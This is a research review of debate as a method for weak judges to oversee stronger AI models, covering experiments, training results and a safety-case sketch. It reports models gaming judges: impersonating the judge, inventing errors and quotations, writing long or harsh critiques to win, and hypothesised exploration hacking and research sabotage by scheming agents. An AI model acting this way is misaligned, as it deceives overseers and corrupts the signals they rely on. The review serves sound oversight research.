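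Letting the debater choose which answer to defend makes a large difference to the judge's score. When the DeepMind team let Gemini 1.5 Pro choose, it picked the correct answer on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the text questions where everything was visible, and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who always believed it would therefore get the same scores without any ability to tell right from wrong.

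The team compared open consultancy with "open debate", in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. Debate no longer led to higher overall accuracy. Judges did better with open consultancy when the article was hidden. When judges could see everything, the best judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

But the judges made different mistakes. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepted correct answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often. For training, the kind of mistake can matter more than overall accuracy.

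Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If the judge of a consultancy approves all 100 answers, its verdicts are 80% accurate, but right and wrong answers get the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer right ones. If the judge of a debate approves 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, its verdicts are only 78% accurate, but right answers get more reward on average, so training pushes the model towards them.

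The DeepMind comparison is limited because the researchers sorted existing debates by which answer the model would have chosen, instead of running new ones. The questions the model got wrong were probably also harder than average, which would make the judge's task harder in both methods.

A lone adviser that isn't told to lie can be quite useful to people, but isn't always. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These participants did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone. But in Recchia and colleagues' experiment with 192 people, participants did worse than the model on its own.

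Double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, is another fairer baseline. The self-play experiment used trained debaters, but it gives the clearest measure of what refutation adds:

| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beats a single consultant by nine points on both easier and harder questions. On the easier questions, almost all of the gain comes from the judge reading a case for each side. On the harder ones, a little over half of the gain comes from this, and the remaining 3.7 points may come from letting the debaters answer each other.

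### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal removed forced lying from both debate and consultancy. A strong model, the *proposer*, writes a solution to a problem. A *critic*, played by the same model, decides whether the solution is correct and argues for that view. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

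The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out the rule behind some coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers could check answers to both kinds of problem automatically.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. This measure penalises a judge who approves every solution. The F1 score for the label "correct" combines the fraction of solutions given that label that really are correct with the fraction of all correct solutions that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the label "incorrect". If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only about 43%, because its F1 scores are 86% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

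The researchers tested five pairs of models. The last column of the table shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, according to the researchers' review of the transcripts:

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% → 98% |
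| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and his co-authors explain the split with two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The first three pairs met this condition. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better, so its critiques gave the judge no useful information. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

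Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. If the critic says that a program fails when its input is empty, a good judge works through the program with an empty input. The judges in the last two pairs tended to report only that the critic disagreed, and they did less checking with a critic present than without one.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training, since it rewards the model for faulty work. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had been too reluctant to accept solutions, and the critic's first statement led it to accept correct ones much more often.

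Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's opening statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. A developer who only wants a label for each answer could ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. The researchers note that later speeches might still help in training, which they didn't test.

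Debate also helps less when the judge already does well without it. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen model as judge, its macro-F1 rose from 69.2% to 80.5% in consultancy but only from 83.3% to 83.7% in debate, so the advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Khan and colleagues had found the reverse with stories the judge couldn't read, where better judges gained more from debate. A plausible reason is that a better judge can check a visible program without help but can't work out what happens in a hidden story, however skilled it is.

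Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and describe the two conditions as a hypothesis that fits their results. In every pair, the conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The experiment could also have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points in the two unsuccessful pairs.

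The experiment also doesn't test whether an honest critic beats a dishonest one. The critic could agree with the proposer and both could win, so neither had to defend something it thought was false. The experiment does show that a sincere second opinion can help a judge. But in the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, and a judge who follows the critic that closely needs the critic to be honest.

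### As the gap in ability grows

In all these tests, the debaters were at most moderately more capable than the judge. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of widening this gap, comparing debate with three other games in which one system oversees another: Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in Elo rating. But in all four games, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

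The study was about *nested* oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check more reliable, but every step adds another chance of failure. If three independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger debaters make judges more accurate is compatible with this. In their debates both sides improved together, and the judge always had genuine quotations to rely on. A judge who has to follow difficult reasoning without such quotations may fall behind as the debaters improve.

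| Debaters and judges | What the judge could see | Compared with | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers and judges, one or two turns (2022) | The story, for a limited time | Excerpts without arguments | No benefit |
| Skilled human debaters, human judges (2023) | Quotations only | Consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time | 84% accuracy against 74% |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (2023) | Quotations only | Same | No benefit (78% against 80%) |
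| GPT-4-Turbo debaters selected for persuasiveness, human judges (2024) | Quotations only | Same | 88% against 78% |
| Gemini debaters, weaker model judges (2024) | Everything | The judge's own answer | Small benefit or none |
| Gemini debaters, model judges (2024) | Everything | Consultant who chooses its answer | No gain in accuracy, but judges rejected more wrong answers |
| Critic better than the judge, judge checks its claims (2026) | Everything | Consultant who defends its own solution | Gains of 7 to 16 points in macro-F1 on three pairs |
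| Critic no better than the judge, judge repeats its claims (2026) | Everything | Same | No measurable benefit on two pairs |

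## Does training models to win debates make their answers more correct?

A judge can benefit from a debate even if the debaters learn nothing from it. But Irving and colleagues propose using the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. Their proposal works only if training improves the system's answers, including when nobody debates them.

This is claim (c), that practical training reaches honest play. Proofs about optimal play can't show whether it does, because training can reinforce only what a model tries. Suppose Bob could always win by finding the false step in Alice's calculation, but at first finds it only once in a thousand attempts. If writing in capital letters persuades the judge once in ten attempts, training will reinforce the capitals first, and Bob may never learn to find false steps.

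To test the claim directly, researchers have to let the model choose its own answers, train it on the judge's verdicts alone, and then check whether its answers are correct. The earliest training experiments did only part of this.

### Training debaters on assigned answers

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described an experiment with Claude 2 in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. One copy of the model argued for the right answer to a question about a story, and another argued for a tempting wrong answer. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, couldn't read the story. Models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote only an opening statement. The more the judge preferred one statement, the larger the reward for its writer and the penalty for the other debater. Meanwhile, the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

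Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two possible answers stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but this had no clear effect on accuracy. The accuracy figures average over debaters of every strength, so the gain seems to come from training the judge, which required correct answers to train on.

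Samuel Arnesen and two colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to debate before a fixed judge. The judge was a much larger model, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to match human verdicts. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

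The trained debater beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the earlier version did (p < 10⁻⁶), although nobody had told the debaters which answers were correct. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but had no visible effect on judges' accuracy.

With training, the debater came to quote almost twice as much of the story. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (the correlation was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

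These are encouraging signs that having an opponent discourages tricks. But in both experiments the researchers supplied the answers and the debaters had to defend the wrong one half the time, so the experiments don't show whether a trained model would give better answers of its own.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by training a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who attacked her solution. Alice and Bob split the reward according to the judge's eight votes. Both could reason privately before writing what the judge would see.

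The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker system was supervising a stronger one for most of training.

For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, first on the judge's votes and then on the correct answers. They used half of the problems for training and measured accuracy on the other half:

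| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. Its gain of about two points over the judge alone is small. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with correct answers.

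The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without the correct answers would probably train past the peak. This would make a model trained with the judge alone worse, but would do little harm to one trained with debate.

To see whether Alice was fooling the judge, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the truth using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. If the judge approves *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right ones and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

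(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

The coefficient is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of the right ones and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, giving a coefficient of 0.44. If Alice learns to sound so convincing that the judge approves 68 right solutions and 28 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.09. The judge's accuracy falls only from 78% to 70%, but Alice's wrong solutions are now rewarded almost as much as her right ones. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and held up for much longer when she faced Bob.

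When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, adopt an authoritative tone, and claim that problems were flawed. Less than a third of the way through training, she was impersonating someone in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. When Alice trained against Bob, she still took mathematical shortcuts but didn't develop the same tricks, and the judge kept checking her work step by step.

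Tricks may spread quickly because they work on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Kenton and colleagues support this with their finding that rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from correct answers did. They can't explain in detail why Bob's presence kept the judge reliable.

The researchers also looked for the cycle that Irving and his co-authors had feared, in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies and start lying again. They tested Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%, and then each seemed to level off. The researchers saw no clear cycles, but they can't explain why accuracy stayed below the level reached by training on correct answers.

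### A weaker judge and a second speech for Alice

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Alice fooled this judge even faster when trained on its votes alone. Training against Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to Bob slowed it further. With that reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the full-strength judge with a single critique.

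This is some of the first evidence that a later speech can help in training, since tests with untrained debaters mostly found no benefit from extra rounds. The extra speech didn't help a full-strength judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep it reliable.

The speeches were less encouraging. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read her reply, and her original solutions improved.

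### Models told to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give a wrong answer. At first she did, making unexplained leaps or ignoring her own calculations. In one case she revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After further training, she solved the problems properly despite the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model that had never received it.

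Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This supports the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the effect isn't specific to debate, because Alice also abandoned the instruction when she trained without Bob. Debate mainly raised the peak and made the judge more reliable. An instruction is also easy to override, so a model that had learned to deceive habitually in earlier training might behave differently. The researchers left that test for later.

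Training didn't correct Bob's behaviour in the same way. When the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, Bob invented arithmetic errors in correct solutions, and the judge accepted them. Bob still did this at the end of training. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

### Critics that hack the judge

Bob caused problems even without instructions to mislead. In early runs with no length limit on his critiques, he wrote increasingly long ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

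They solved this by telling Bob to write at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reducing his reward if he wrote more. All three limits kept Alice's accuracy stable. At 150 words Bob used more bold text and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated the debate. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit can rule out good critiques as well as bad ones.

Bob's standard instructions were to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions and objects only to errors that change the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and he ended up as adversarial as a Bob instructed to find the strongest evidence against Alice. Some of his objections were fair, such as pointing out steps that Alice had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

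The scoring makes this unsurprising. Suppose Alice's solution is correct. If Bob says so, the judge gives her all eight votes and Bob earns nothing. If he makes an unfounded objection that wins two votes, he earns 0.25. Honesty is therefore not Bob's best strategy in this game, and he learned a better one in training. In the 2018 proposal, both debaters could give the same answer, so neither had to attack a correct one. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but this did no better than training Alice alone.

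Their post argues that Bob doesn't have to be honest, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob can therefore argue one side as hard as possible, like a lawyer. If Alice's solution survives every attack, including unfair ones, it is probably sound. The researchers admit that Bob didn't live up to this ideal. He found specific mistakes when there were some, but he also shouted about catastrophic flaws and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

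A further experiment suggests that Bob knew more than he could convey to the judge. The researchers stopped training Alice and gave Bob the correct verdicts on her solutions. He learned to label her solutions well when rewarded for labelling them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

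The task may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end with the right number. So even if Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. The argument for debate depends on the judge needing to check only one disputed step.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players. They see their results as a positive sign overall, but think this depends on keeping the two sides balanced.

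### Why answers can improve while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment and saw the critic exploit the judge more openly. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, a standard set. Training with debate made the proposer's solutions more accurate than training on the judge's verdicts alone, but less accurate than training on correct answers.

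At the same time, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that the solutions kept improving when the judge was getting worse. But a proposer learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, so it can learn even if it loses most debates:

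| State of the debate (invented figures) | Chance that a right solution wins | Chance that a wrong solution wins | What the proposer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair critic | 80% | 30% | Right solutions pay much better |
| Harsh critic | 20% | 5% | Right solutions still pay better |
| Critic who always wins | 1% | 1% | Nothing |

Wells and colleagues' critic seems to have moved the debate to roughly the second row. The first critic that Kenton and colleagues trained had no word limit, and it pushed the debate towards the third row.

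Kenton and colleagues think the experiments differ mainly in how much the models had left to learn. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to make the task harder. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from using those tokens better. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' model, debate no longer had a clear advantage, because this judge was almost always right from the start.

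The judge's ability also matters. Kenton and colleagues' full-strength judge worked through each solution before voting, while their weakened judge was easily swayed, as was Wells and colleagues' small judge. Elasky and colleagues had likewise found, without training, that a critic helps only if the judge checks its claims.

Wells and colleagues warn against reading too much into their accuracy figures, because they ran each method only once and spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. They blame the harsh critiques on their rules, which reward the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. Kenton and colleagues' one-critique debate had the same two rules, and letting Alice speak last worked better with the weakened judge.

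### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper stand-in. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), they imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting those that did best with the judge:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
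2. A weaker model reads each solution with each critique and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers take the most damaging of every ten critiques.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, they take the solution that does best against those critiques.
5. They check whether the selected solution really is correct.

One study tested this on 28 questions in three areas: programming, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematics. On the programming questions, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critic made them more accurate, and letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further. On the Lean proofs, adding a critic improved accuracy, but letting the proposer reply reduced it.

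Selecting the most damaging critiques gave no significant improvement in any area over using an ordinary critic that followed instructions. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly because averaging several gave a steadier estimate of each solution's quality. If this holds in real training, much of the benefit of debate comes from having a critic at all, and the contest between two improving players matters less than Irving and his co-authors expected.

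Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests point the other way. Training with a critic that stayed fixed worked no better than training with no critic, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train Bob along with Alice. The difference may come from the amount of training. For each question separately, Arcadia Alignment chose among solutions that the model would have written anyway. A proposer that trains for thousands of steps could learn a trick that gets past a fixed critic on every question, as Alice did with the fixed judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks. It also says the method can't detect a small benefit from a better critic, because its estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter. It adds that harder questions might reveal such a benefit.

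One of its published examples shows that a winning critique can be only loosely related to the truth. The problem is to find the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a star with two tips, a walker starting at the centre reaches a tip on the first move and returns to the centre on the second. Half of the time, the next move reaches the other tip. Otherwise, the walker goes to the same tip again and back to the centre, which uses two moves. If *x* is the average number of moves still needed from the centre once one tip has been visited, then *x* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + *x*), so *x* = 3. Adding the first two moves gives a total of 5.

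The proposer's formula gives 6, which is wrong. A weak critique also miscalculated the true value as 6, so it found no error, and the judge put the chance that the solution was correct at 59%. A strong critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The strong critique was right that the solution was incorrect, but 4 is not the true value either. Selection or training on the judge's verdicts would still reward that critique.

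### A protocol with better guarantees

These experiments use simple rules, and better ones might stop critics from winning with unfounded objections. Prover-estimator debate is an obvious candidate, because its estimator has to give accurate probabilities instead of attacking whatever claims it sees. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to debate this way about long stories. They updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, in line with the theory's requirement that the estimator respond well to the prover's strategy.

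The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not be able to find an equilibrium that has the right incentives, and they don't think the models' small size fully explains the failure.

The experiment illustrates how claim (c) can fail, but it is a weak test of the protocol. A model of this size has trouble splitting a claim about a long story into useful parts, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. Guan and Hou also departed from the theory's scoring by training the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on the sub-claims. In the original game, the estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's.

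### Checking the critic's objections

If critics learn to invent errors, developers could have another model check the critics' reports. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, does this for mathematical proofs. One part of the system writes proofs and another, the *verifier*, looks for problems in them. A further check, called *meta-verification*, tests whether those problems are real. Shao and colleagues say that this greatly reduced the number of invented problems.

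They then used the verifier to train the proof writer, rewarding the writer for finding and fixing problems before it submitted a proof. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to check, so the researchers used more computing power for verification. This let them label difficult proofs automatically and use the labels to improve the verifier. The resulting model did well on competition mathematics.

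This addresses the weakness that both Wells and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found. It isn't debate, though, because the verifier doesn't win by getting a proof rejected, and no weaker judge decides between two sides. Wells and colleagues suggest doing something similar within debate by penalising the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is unfounded. The judge would still have to recognise when the proposer had shown this.

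### Use in released models

Kenton and colleagues present debate as a research direction and don't name any released model that Google trained with it. One obstacle is the computing resources it needs. Debate training took more steps to reach peak performance than training only the Alice role, and playing both roles may have interfered with the model's learning. Using a separate model for each role would take twice the memory.

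*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers use self-play mainly to generate training data for weaker models, rather than to align models during training. The survey appeared a year before the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and developers rarely describe their training in full, so some may use debate without saying so.

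## If the honest side wins, is the action good and the system honest?

A verdict shows only that the judge preferred one proposal to the other. If Alice proposes a trip to Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the traveller can afford neither, the judge still has to name a winner. Even if the honest debater deserves to win, taking the trip they proposed could put the traveller in debt.

Supporters of debate can reply that the debaters choose their own proposals. Bob could have said "Stay at home", so a proposal that survives every challenge must at least look better to the judge than doing nothing. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue that inaction is usually a safe fallback in the long run. If a system recognises that a question depends on a disagreement between people, it can pick an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or ask people to deliberate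 further. If a decision might be catastrophic, people can delay it and gather more data.

They admit that this isn't always possible. A driver whose brakes fail may not know whether to swerve left or right, but has to choose immediately. The reply also holds only if at least one debater thinks of the better option and is willing to mention it, and two copies of the same model may overlook the same options.

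### Better according to whom?

Whether an action is better depends on both facts, such as the price of a flight to Bali, and values, such as how much the traveller minds the heat. Bob can correct a judge who is wrong about the price, but he mostly has to accept the judge's preferences.

People's first answers about their own values can still be mistaken. Irving and Askell therefore aim for the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help noticing their own biases. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. In a debate, the opponent supplies some of what the judge would have thought of with more time. But Irving and Askell are unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from both reasoning and intuition.

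They also expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing after reflection. In a trust game, for example, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Communities may disagree about whether it's right to return at least half. On questions like this, a developer who chooses the judge partly chooses the answer. Debate doesn't remove that choice, although a system could report the disagreement instead of taking a side.

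Irving and Askell suggest an experiment that could test debate on such questions even when nobody knows the right answer. It builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers under names that sounded either white or African American. The names affected how often employers replied. Irving and Askell ask what would happen if people heard a short debate before deciding. An argument against an applicant based on her name might sound so plainly racist that the judge would reject it. But a judge who was comfortable with the prejudice might instead reward debaters for reinforcing it.

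This test doesn't require anyone to know whether Eve deserves an interview, because most people agree that her name shouldn't matter. It would detect one known bias, but it couldn't show that the judge's other values were sound.

### Debates without a right answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models for their views several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

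Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, then let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might hear that the judge was vindictive. All four models switched sides much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge (p < .0001).

Suiting the proposal to the judge makes sense for a vacation. On a moral question, this could lead both debaters to defend what the judge already thinks, leaving nobody to present the other view. Supporters of debate can answer that a debater gains by disagreeing whenever it can change the judge's mind. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the models chose sides without being trained on which choices win. The judge was also told to be objective rather than play the character described to the debaters, so the results don't show whether flattery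 would have worked.

The judge tended to favour the same side of a question whoever defended it. The last column of the table gives the figure that a judge who tossed a coin would produce:

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more popular side | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

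This could be good news if the judge recognised the better action however well each side argued. Some questions were easy, such as whether a student should look up answers online during an exam. But the judge may also have made up its mind before the debate, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Without correct answers, we can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

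All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues see this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, a judge that shared the debaters' moral views would produce the same result. This explanation is more plausible because, when GPT-5 separately compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own views as clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < .0001). The models' advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from writing better arguments for what they believed.

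When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker also won more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. Kovařík and Carey had suggested treating a large advantage for the last speaker as a sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a later experiment by the same group, had both debaters speak at the same time to avoid this bias. It used human judges, but its questions all had factual answers, so it doesn't show whether debate improves people's moral judgments.

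### A research agent trained through debate

Even if the judge is right about which action is better, a developer still needs to know whether the system will behave well during real work. Buhl and colleagues address this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They sketch what one might look like for a future system that is slightly more capable than people and whose work excludes questions of value.

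The system helps an AI company with its research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how to improve a method for removing knowledge from a model, and let it use the datacentre freely for about 12 hours. It returns something like a research paper, which might have taken a person one or two weeks, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

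The developers would have to defend four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has become good at the debate game | A proof that efficient players exist, and signs that training has converged | The agent may have avoided trying some strong arguments |
| 2. Good play means that the agent is mostly honest | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judgment | Judges may make systematic errors, and some truths may lack a suitable argument |
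| 3. The agent stays mostly honest during deployment | Debate and retraining continue while it works | Retraining must be frequent enough to catch changes in behaviour |
| 4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An analysis of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | The agent may find ways to do more harm with fewer actions |

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a system with bad motives counts as honest if competition forces it to answer correctly. This makes the case easier to argue, because developers don't have to discover the system's motives. But the case then depends on debate continuing to apply that pressure.

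The second claim requires the debate to reach nearly the same answers as a process that explores the whole tree of arguments and asks a human judge about every branch. Buhl and colleagues worry that even this process could approve a falsehood if a debater shifted the meaning of a word between branches, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but the protocol they had in mind, prover-estimator debate, can't. They hope a future protocol will combine the two.

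### Arguments that a model never tries

A model might deliberately avoid an argument so that training doesn't reinforce it. Suppose Bob's usual objections to a false claim win 60% of the time. Another objection would win 90% of the time, but raising it would teach the judge to spot a trick that Bob uses when he plays Alice. If Bob never raises it, his win rate levels off at 60%.

Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. It makes the first claim false, and the second claim then loses its support, because the theorems about honest play apply to debaters who use their best strategies. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they may both avoid the same arguments, and Alice's false answers will then go unrefuted. The developer would see the reward level off, just as it would at a real equilibrium.

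Buhl and colleagues have no reliable safeguard against this yet, but they suggest several tests:

- Keep Alice fixed and train Bob to beat her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
- Generate many arguments with a trusted model and pick the best. This gives a minimum for how much the debater should be able to improve by exploring.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
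- Deliberately create models that hold back, and see which training methods overcome it.

Both tests can miss arguments that Alice is holding back. In the first, Bob will fail to beat Alice if he avoids the same arguments she does. In the second, a weaker trusted model may never find the arguments that matter. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods for examining what happens inside a model. The mathematics experiment in which Alice stopped following an instruction to answer wrongly didn't test for a learned habit of holding back.

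The best argument given for this approach is that it replaces a vague question with a more precise one. Developers only have to show that the model isn't giving up much reward, rather than define scheming or prove that the model isn't doing it. But this helps only if the reward is trustworthy, because a Bob who explores thoroughly will also find the judge's weaknesses.

### How many mistakes can the setting absorb?

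If the first three claims hold, the agent still makes mistakes on a small fraction ε of its actions. Whether that is safe depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Suppose ε is 0.1%, mistakes are independent, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, so it makes one mistake per run on average. If a single mistake can cause a disaster, about 63% of runs will be at risk. If a disaster takes at least ten mistakes, only about one run in 9 million will be at risk.

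A scheming agent's bad actions wouldn't be independent of each other. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average would still be one per run. An average of one bad action per run therefore guarantees only that at most one run in ten contains ten or more. The theorem about prover-estimator debate likewise limits errors only on average over questions.

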